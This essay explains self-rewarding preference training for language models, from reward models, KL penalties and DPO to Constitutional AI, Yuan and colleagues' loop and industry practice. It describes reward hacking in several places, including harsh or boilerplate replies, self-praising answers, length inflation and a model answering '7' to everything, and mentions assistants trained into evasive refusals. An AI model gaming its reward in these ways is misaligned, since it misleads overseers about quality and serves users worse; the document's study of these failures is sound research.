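# Can self-training on model-generated preferences stay anchored to human intent?

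## What it means to train on a model's own preferences

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, most of it by people, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. This stage, called pretraining, does not make the model good at answering questions, turning down dangerous requests or admitting ignorance. Developers train those skills in later stages, and much of that training uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. People used to make nearly all of these comparisons, but models now make many of them. In some systems, a model compares its own answers, trains on its judgments and repeats the process.

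Training on a model's own preferences is attractive because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and because people may be poor judges of answers at the edge of a model's ability. The danger is that the model gets better at satisfying its own grading while its answers move away from human intent, with no signal inside the training loop to show it. Human intent here means what the people a model serves would endorse on informed reflection. No dataset contains this, and labels and scores only approximate it, some of them badly.

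### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Developers ask people to compare answers rather than grade them because people find comparing easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that their raters were far more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

Most training methods need a number, though, and a reward model supplies one. It is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

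$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it 88%, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of them. When the scorer is itself in training, a rising average score may therefore reflect a shifted scale rather than better answers.

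In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the raters. The model being trained is called the policy when it writes answers. The reward model scores those answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christiano and colleagues showed that this works at scale on simulated robots and Atari games, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. Contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. With 700 such comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers themselves taught one robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

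One of their side experiments, on when to collect comparisons, matters more here than the backflips. Normally, comparisons kept arriving throughout training, so the reward model was trained on the policy's behaviour as it changed. In a variant, the team gathered every comparison at the start and trained the policy against the resulting reward model. Performance was poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The researchers think the policy had moved on to situations the early comparisons did not cover, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

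A program generated the labels in that experiment from the true game score, always favouring the clip with more points. The failure therefore came from correct labels becoming outdated, not from careless raters. It may not be as severe when a language model acts as the judge, because a language model has far more general knowledge than a small network fitted to clips of Pong. But a training loop that collects human labels once and then relies on the model's own judgement is in a similar position.

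### The penalty for moving away

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for departing from a fixed starting point, the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

that is, expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy favours answers that were improbable under the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which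 the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring reply.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second scores one point higher. With $\beta = 10$ the second answer rises only to about 11%. With $\beta = 1$ it reaches 23%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it takes more than 99.9%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

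Under that reading, the formula also has a weakness, because it gives false evidence the same weight as true evidence. If a judge overrates flattery by one point, flattering answers gain as much probability as answers that are really one point better. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the formula has no term for human intent.

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. They rearranged it to express the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability, plus a term that depends on $Z(x)$. That term cancels when the reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

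Papers differ in where they put $\beta$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) multiplies the divergence by $1/\beta$, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiplies the reward by $\beta$, so in both a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more weight relative to the divergence. From here on, $\beta$ always multiplies the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes divergence more strongly.

### From human labels to the model's own

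This mathematics doesn't require the comparisons to come from a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. It answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its answers using a written principle, and rewrote them. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

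In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model, typically a pretrained model without fine-tuning, chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". These preferences produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model. The team then used that reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning. When crowdworkers compared the finished models, they rated the one trained on AI labels as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm.

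Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, so the labels reflected how close each choice was. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities jumped to nearly 0% or 100% and were no longer well calibrated. The team had to limit them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained assistant drifted towards more extreme responses.

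The judge in that work (the model that scores or ranks answers) was frozen, meaning it stayed the same while the policy changed. A live judge changes along with the policy; in the simplest case, the two are the same model. A self-rewarding loop is a repeated cycle in which a model's own judgements supply the preference pairs or rewards for its training. Each pass of generating answers, judging them and updating the model is a round. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known form of the loop.

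Developers have since used self-judging in released systems. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes a system that combines writing and judging more closely. For tasks whose answers are hard to verify, the developers dropped the conventional reward model. The network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. The developers describe the scoring as highly robust and say a minimal set of diverse human annotations was enough, but their description of the method gives no figures for either claim.

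### How much of the loop is still human

Whether a method trains only on model-generated preferences is a matter of degree, because people have shaped the outcome at several points even when no person compares two answers during training.

- Pretraining text comes first and is easy to forget. The feedback model in Constitutional AI had usually had no preference training at all, so its sense of what counts as harmful came from human writing, a few worked examples and the principles in front of it.
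- Seed data, the human-written or human-ranked examples used before the first round, set the starting point. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only where the scores ranked the answers as people had.
- Someone words the rubric or the principles, and the wording can matter enormously. With one five-point rubric, Yuan and colleagues' starting model ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time. With a differently phrased five-point scale, the same model managed 26.6%.
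- The choice of prompts decides which behaviour the loop touches. Of the prompts behind the harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI, people wrote 42,496, and a model produced the other 140,335 by imitating examples.
- Developers pick the stopping rule, even when they hand its application to a machine. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare the new answers with the previous ones.
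- The final evaluation steers too, since a developer who dislikes the result can change the recipe and run it again. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers for more than 18,000 comparisons between versions of their models.

A training loop can therefore use few human labels and still draw on a lot of human information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, argues that the reward from automated graders in medicine stays human-grounded because medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine what the grader learns to reward. This seems right, but the human origin of the grader's standards doesn't guarantee that they will survive many rounds of training against them.

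Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, place the differences on a scale. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey fall in the middle. Chen, Wang and Qu treat every such loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. They conclude that fully closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. They say nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough.

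### Score, label and intent

Discussions of "alignment with preferences" often conflate three possible training targets. The judge's score is the quantity that training raises, a proxy reward that stands in for what people want. Human labels record what particular raters chose, under particular instructions, in the time they had. Human intent is what the people concerned would endorse after informed reflection.

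Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers which response was more harmless. A stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, so crowdworkers preferred refusals, and the assistant became evasive on sensitive topics. They had answered the question correctly, but their labels didn't match Anthropic's intent because they were asked only about harmlessness. For the Constitutional AI tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection.

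This change also complicates the main result. The models trained on human harm labels learned from comparisons made under the old instructions, but crowdworkers graded them under the new ones. Some of the advantage of AI labels over human labels probably comes from the new instructions being better than the old ones.

In the same project, the reward score diverged from human intent when models trained too long against the partly AI-labelled reward model. They became overly harsh with users, or added comforting boilerplate ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of their replies to hostile prompts. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its proxy reward without improving, or while worsening, what that reward is meant to measure. The training loop has collapsed when true quality falls while the proxy reward stays high or keeps rising. Collapse is easy to see in mathematics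 because the right answers are known, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes self-assessed reward rising there as true accuracy falls. Advice, tone and judgement have no answer key, so the same divergence could continue for longer before anyone noticed.

Fairly high agreement between a judge and human labels does not by itself keep training anchored to human intent. Chen and colleagues justify using language-model judges by citing their agreement with people, which is about 80%. The judges and people still differ on about one comparison in five, and training samples those cases unevenly because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever the judge overrates.

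What would it take, then, to say that a loop has stayed on course? The useful property is one that somebody can measure. A loop is anchored if its judgements keep agreeing with fresh, independent human judgements of its current outputs. For round $t$, take pairs of answers from the current policy $\pi_t$, let the current judge $J_t$ and a human rater $H$ each choose, and record

$$A_t = \Pr_{(y_1,y_2)\sim\pi_t}\big[J_t(x,y_1,y_2) = H(x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

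The raters must not see the judge's verdict, or they may defer to it. The answers must come from the current policy. The Pong experiment failed because its labels, though accurate, described behaviour the policy no longer showed. $A_t$ may fall even as a model improves, because its answers to a prompt may become more alike in quality, and people will then disagree with one another more often. $A_t$ should therefore be compared with the rate at which two human raters agree on the same pairs.

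Developers can check this in two ways. In a spot-check, people label a small sample of the current outputs or judgements, which estimates $A_t$ directly. An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled items, kept out of training, which the judge grades again after each round. It needs less labelling because people label it only once, and it shows whether the judge has changed, but not how the judge handles kinds of answer that first appeared after the set was labelled. Yuan and colleagues tested their judge on held-out answers that people had already ranked, so their figures measure how it grades old material and do not establish whether the loop was anchored.

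Even a perfect $A_t$ would tie the loop to labels rather than intent. For example, a judge that rewarded evasive refusals would have passed fresh spot-checks if Anthropic had run them under its old instructions.

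## Running the loop, round by round

Yuan and colleagues built the standard version of the loop at Meta and New York University in 2024, starting from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. Current models are far stronger, but the procedure is still worth studying because it is simple enough to follow one prompt all the way through, and because several of the published numbers got worse while the headline numbers improved.

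### The starting model

The loop needs a model that can already answer questions and grade answers a little. The seed data, 3,200 answers and 1,630 judging examples, came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations. For the answers, the team used only English opening exchanges that people had ranked highest. Each judging example has an instruction, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. People had ranked the Open Assistant answers but had not written justifications or scores, so the team had a model trained on the 3,200 answers write them, then filtered them using the human rankings. The team also discarded some examples with a score of 4 because there were too many of them.

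Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets produces $M_1$. The paper counts this as iteration 1, although $M_1$ has not yet trained on any preference pairs of its own. $M_2$ and $M_3$ each come from one round of self-reward, so the paper's three iterations include only two such rounds.

### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour's tree keeps filling my gutters with leaves. How should I bring it up with her?" This prompt and the answers and scores that follow are invented, but the settings are those of Yuan and colleagues. Their new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained for conversation. It wrote each prompt after seeing eight examples, six from the human-written seed data and two written by a model. Filters then removed near-copies.

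$M_1$ writes four answers, sampled with enough randomness to make them differ, and then grades each one by adding up points, up to five. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being direct, comprehensive, well organised and written in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expertly tailored to the user. The model writes a brief justification before it gives the total. Because the grading is also partly random, $M_1$ grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.

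| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: a friendly opening line and an offer to share the cost of a gutter guard | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| B: a long guide with headings, a script and a paragraph on the neighbour's legal duties | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: general advice about staying calm | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| D: advice to start with a solicitor's letter | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

B and D become the preference pair, with B as the winner. The loop doesn't use A or C again. If the best and worst answers had tied, the loop would have discarded the prompt.

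Suppose B's paragraph on the law is wrong. A judge could mark B down for the error, but none of the five points is for accuracy. The person with the blocked gutters might well have preferred A. Averaging three gradings reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Picking the top answer out of four makes this worse, because an answer the judge overrates is more likely to come top.

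The pair then goes to DPO. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, and taking $M_1$ as the reference model, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}-\log\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

At the start the policy and the reference are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives B a 50% chance of beating D. Suppose training doubles the probability of B and cuts that of D to a tenth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value the team used, the implied chance rises only to 57%. To reach 90%, the ratio of B's probability to D's would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can add up to a shift that large because the probability of an answer is a product over hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the two answers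 have 600 tokens between them, an average change of under 4% per token is enough.

DPO uses only which response the judge scored higher, not the scores themselves. It therefore treats a pair scored 4.67 and 2.33 the same as a pair scored 3.67 and 3.33, even though the second is nearly a tie.

The first round used 3,964 such pairs to train $M_1$ into $M_2$. The update also changed the judge, which shares weights with the policy, even though none of the pairs contained an example of judging. $M_2$ then answered the next batch of prompts and graded its own answers, which yielded 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$. That second batch took at least 83,000 judgements, since each prompt had four answers and each answer was graded three times. This volume helps explain why developers want to automate the work.

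The losing answers are essential. In one variant, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 11,254 examples that it had generated itself and scored 5 out of 5. Against the model trained only on the human-written answers, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons and lost 30%. They found no configuration in which training on winning answers alone helped.

### What improved and what did not

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The judging figures are the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

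| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 wins | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% | – | 50.7% | 34.4% |
| $M_1$ (judging examples added) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| $M_2$ (one round) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| $M_3$ (two rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% | 31.9% |

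The win rate doubled in two rounds, and $M_3$ finished ahead of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4. That was a striking result at the time for a model whose fine-tuning had used a few thousand human examples.

Answers also became 2.3 times as long. The grading instruction mentions conciseness under the fourth point and reserves the fifth for answers without extraneous information, so the wording discouraged padding, and the answers grew anyway. The team acknowledge that length is known to correlate with estimated quality and may account for some of the gain. The published figures don't separate the two. (Meta-Rewarding, a later version of the loop, added a length control as well as training for the judge.)

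The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval. The team also ran nine benchmarks with fixed answers, and scores fell on seven of them between $M_1$ and $M_3$. They describe performance as roughly maintained and suggest that the training prompts had little to do with these skills. They also point out that several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored by which option the model found most probable, which is far from what the loop trains. These explanations are reasonable for the multiple-choice tests but less convincing for GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model lost 2.6 and 3.6 points.

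Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. The results here seem to show the reverse. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, categories such as writing, role-play and the humanities rose from 8.55 to 9.10 between $M_1$ and $M_3$, while mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. The source of the reward mostly explains the conflict. Self-training on mathematics works well when an answer key or a program checks the answers. This loop had no answer key, so $M_1$ graded calculations with the same five-point rubric as poems. In the open-ended categories, success was measured by another language model's grades, so some of the improvement may be in whatever GPT-4 and the loop's own judge both score highly.

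Only people can settle that, and the human evaluation covered just 50 prompts. Three of the paper's own authors compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. They preferred each successive model by a wider margin over the one trained only on human-written answers, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This is evidence that the loop produced improvements people can see, at least for two rounds and one starting model. The team ran no safety evaluation, and they list reward hacking as an open question.

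The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points in total, but 13.6 of those points came from adding the 1,630 human-filtered judging examples, before any self-training. Two rounds of self-reward added the other three, raising agreement from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%. If the 541 test examples were independent comparisons, which is only a rough assumption, each percentage would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and these two steps would be hard to tell from noise. Other measures of agreement also rose over the two rounds, so there was probably some improvement. The team guesses that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

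They also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model sometimes failed to produce a score in the required format, and the scores it did produce converged on 4. Since ties produce no pairs, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. These models still beat the starting point, but they lagged far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the gap widened in the second round. Much of the improvement therefore depended on a fairly small amount of human ranking.

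### Choices in building a loop

**Live or frozen judge.** The argument for a live judge is that a frozen one limits how far the policy can improve and may become less reliable as the policy's answers change. But a frozen judge at least applies a fixed standard, whereas a score that rises under a live judge may only mean that the judge's standard has changed.

Yuan and colleagues present the live judge as the main advantage of their method, but they did not run the obvious comparison of keeping $M_1$ as the judge for the second round. We therefore don't know how much a better judge contributed to $M_3$. The gain in agreement was 1.7 points, so the contribution may be small. A compromise that takes little extra compute would be to train on the live judge's scores while a frozen copy of $M_1$ grades a sample of the same answers to detect changes in the grading.

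A developer can also use a larger model as the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) compared judges for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, including models with 7, 8 and 30 billion. Self-judging gave results close to those from the larger judges on four benchmarks covering medicine, science and research questions. This suggests that a stronger judge may help less than expected. The comparison doesn't show whether a policy and judge with the same blind spots would still do as well after many rounds.

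A model trained with DPO can judge answers without writing a grade. DPO expresses reward as a ratio of probabilities, so the model can score an answer by how much more probable that answer has become since training began. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that generate images. It starts with 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of the available data. Each round, it generates eight images per prompt, pairs the best with the worst, and mixes human pairs back into the training data.

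Most of their scores rose over two or three rounds. They say the method consistently outperforms its rivals, but on PickScore, an automated estimate of human preference, their smaller model scored 21.00, slightly below the 21.07 of a model trained on the full human data. An implicit judge avoids the work of writing critiques, but it also leaves no written reasons to inspect. It favours whatever training has already made more likely, which seems risky without the human pairs to counteract it.

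A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Scoring four answers takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position. The gap grows quickly with more answers. Scores also allow a developer to keep only prompts where the best answer is good in absolute terms. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek unveils new technique for smarter, scalable AI reward models* points out that a model built to pick the better of two answers cannot easily rate a single one. But scores cluster, as they did at 4 in the loop without judging examples. Comparison forces a choice between answers that would get the same score, though some of those choices will be close to arbitrary. Averaging several scores, or having the judge write a critique before it gives a number, recovers some of the lost detail.

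One model's agreement with human rankings was 65.1% under one five-point rubric and 26.6% under another, mostly because of how the rubrics were structured. Both covered relevance, completeness and expertise, but the better one awarded points one at a time, whereas the other described five grades of answer and had the model pick one. Yuan and colleagues think the model had trouble breaking that single choice into smaller questions. Scores under the worse rubric correlated negatively with human rankings, at −0.18, so a loop built on it would have trained the model slightly towards answers that people liked less. A stronger model might cope with either wording, but a developer can check this before the first round using a few hundred human-ranked answers.

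**Fixed or self-made prompts.** A fixed pool of prompts keeps the subject matter steady between rounds, so changes in scores are easier to interpret. The pool here also draws on outside human input, because Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, was trained using more than a million human annotations. Self-made prompts remove this dependence and never run out. In a small test of 30 cases, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ could all write new prompts, though the two later models tended to start answering them as well. But a model that writes its own prompts may drift towards those for which it already rates its own answers highly. Yuan and colleagues say that real users would ideally supply the prompts, so that training reflects what users want. This seems right, because users' prompts carry information about human needs even when nobody labels the answers.

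**DPO in rounds or online reinforcement learning.** In each round of DPO, all the judging happens before training. This takes relatively little compute and gives people a chance to read some of the pairs and throw out bad ones. The drawback is that the pairs reflect the policy as it was at the start of the round, and the policy changes during training.

Online reinforcement learning generates and judges fresh answers throughout training, and it uses the size of the differences between their scores. The method in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, credits each answer with its reward minus the average for that prompt. In the gutter example, where the average is 3.5, B gets +1.17, A +0.17, C −0.17 and D −1.17. All four answers contribute, and B's wide lead counts for more than A's narrow one. But the judge must run constantly,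 which takes more compute, and any quirk in its scoring affects the policy within a few steps instead of at the next round. Rounds therefore look safer for a team that is unsure of its judge.

### How developers use self-judging

Anthropic was using the idea in a released product within months. According to *Claude's Character* (2024), the company added "character training" with the Claude 3 models to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Researchers first write a list of traits, for example "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then writes messages a person might send that relate to a trait. It writes several responses to each message with the traits in view, then ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic trains a separate preference model on those rankings, and that model supplies the reward.

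RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who describes character training as like Constitutional AI but "without any human data". That is true of the comparisons, but people chose the traits. Anthropic calls building and adjusting them a relatively hands-on process in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. They check the finished behaviour and reword the trait if the result is bad. Anthropic also notes that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, but that being engaging is not the same as having a good character. A team that judged the training by user enthusiasm could easily have missed the difference.

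Claude uses the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to rank responses, and earlier Claude models, along with outside experts, gave input while Anthropic was writing it. Claude has therefore had some influence on the standard as well as on the judgements made under it, though people still decided what went in, and self-ranking is only part of the training. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that its most effective methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others and training it on richer descriptions of its character. It also reports that improving the quality of the training responses helped consistently.

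Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, came closer to Yuan and colleagues' loop. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own answers against rubrics, and the results became its reward. Moonshot first used existing preference datasets to teach it to judge. The rubrics included general values such as clarity and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request.

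Moonshot also added rules to prevent reward hacking. An answer may not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and it may not contain any sentence explaining why the answer is good, presumably because earlier answers had done both. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rules penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics favour a single decisive recommendation.

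Throughout training, Moonshot updated K2's judge using the policy's current answers to mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable solutions. It did this to try to keep the judge accurate, and expected the improvement to carry over to subjective questions. The training may well help the judge spot a contradiction or an unsupported step, but it is much less clear that checking algebra helps it tell whether a letter of condolence is kind. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. These votes are some evidence of quality because they are new human judgements of the finished model, but they cannot isolate what self-judging contributed.

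Its successor extends the method from conversation to models that write code, search the web or produce documents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes judges that grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, on top of rewards from automatic checks. To make the judges harder to game, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks. This should help against answers that exploit the wording of one rubric, but it will help less with a weakness in the judges themselves, which would affect how they read every rubric.

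In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy also serves as the judge, but this happens one stage before the final model, when the developers train separate specialists for different domains. They then train a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the single model writes. The released model can therefore inherit a specialist's preferences, including any the specialist learned by training on its own judgments, even though the released model isn't trained on its own judgments.

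All of these developers combine self-judging with something outside it, whether automatic checks, human annotations or researchers who watch the model's behaviour. In describing their methods, they give no figure for how often the self-judge agreed with people on the current policy's answers. As Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only the work that the laboratories publish, so better measurements may exist in private.

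## Predicting where repeated self-reward leads

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-reward. For simple rewards, we can work out on paper what many more rounds would do. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. We can follow a loop by applying that rule again in every round, with the latest model as the new reference.

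### One prompt under majority vote

The simplest self-reward needs no grading. The model answers a maths question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common result and 0 if it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use this method to represent a whole family of rewards that come from a model's own outputs and confidence. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on tasks with checkable answers.)

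Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the most common answer. An exact update turns it into

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor, about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. An answer that starts with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four rounds. These shares would be the same whether or not the answer is correct.

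A stronger penalty slows this down without changing where it ends. With $\beta = 10$, the share takes forty rounds to reach 0.97, because $t$ rounds multiply the odds by $e^{t/\beta}$. The effect compounds because the latest model becomes the reference after each round. If the original model stayed the reference, the share would stop at 0.64 with $\beta = 1$, however long training continued.

Real training takes gradient steps, and each step covers only part of the distance to the exact solution. If each step covers a tenth of that distance, the first raises the share from 0.40 to about 0.42 instead of 0.64. He et al. prove that the share still converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same throughout and every step makes progress. Their theorem states the progress assumption too weakly, since a share that keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts could level off at 0.70. The proof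 in their appendix relies on a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. Their convergence rate, in which the remaining gap is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, holds only for exact updates. With $\beta = 1$, once the share is close to 1, each exact update removes 63% of the remaining gap, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 6%.

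The assumption that the most common answer never changes is reasonable when the model votes with many samples. In single-problem tests with 1,024 samples per step, the leading answer stayed in front as its share rose from 7–15% to over 98% in 50 steps. The assumption is less safe with eight samples, the default in He and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the leading answer has a share of 0.40, the runner-up has 0.30 and the rest is scattered. In a vote of eight, the runner-up beats the leader about 29% of the time and ties with it another 16%. One exact update on a vote that the runner-up wins would raise its share to 0.54, putting it ahead. Small steps average over many votes, so the original leader would still usually win, but either answer could win if their shares started close together.

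### Many prompts at once

Now suppose the most common answer starts with a share of 0.40 on every prompt. It is right on 60% of prompts, and on the other 40% the right answer starts with a share of 0.30. With $\beta = 1$ and exact updates, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Share of the most common answer | How often that answer is right | Accuracy of a single sampled answer | Right answer's share where the most common answer is wrong |
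|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Accuracy rises from 0.36 to 0.60 without any outside information, so someone who asks the model once is now far more likely to get a right answer. But training has only made one sample as accurate as a vote among many samples from the original model, whose most common answer was already right on 60% of prompts.

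The model's calibration improves and then gets worse. It starts out underconfident, assigning a probability of 0.40 to answers that are right 60% of the time. After one round it assigns them 0.64, which is nearly correct. Every later round makes it more overconfident, until it is certain of every answer and wrong on 40% of prompts. The same mechanism produces the gain in accuracy and the miscalibration. The reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

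The loop also makes right answers rarer when they were not the model's most common answer. On prompts where the most common answer is wrong, ten samples from the original model would include the right answer 97% of the time, compared with 13% after four rounds. People who check the outputs later can only pick out a good answer if the model still produces one.

Whether the loop improves accuracy depends on the starting model. With these starting shares, it does so only if the model's most common answer is right on more than a third of prompts. If that answer is right on a fifth, accuracy falls from 0.32 to 0.20, while the reward and the model's confidence rise exactly as before.

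Real runs can do worse than this. In the table, each prompt sharpens separately, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so strengthening one answer changes the others. Majority voting also gives the full reward to a model that ignores the questions and answers "7" to everything, because its answers always match.

The exact solution would never end up there in one round. If "7" starts with a probability of 1% on some prompt, moving all the probability to it incurs a penalty of 4.6 with $\beta = 1$, while the reward is at most 1. But gradient descent on shared parameters doesn't jump to the exact solution, and He and colleagues' default settings have no KL penalty. In one of their tests, agreement reached 100% while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero, which the calculation for separate prompts would not predict.

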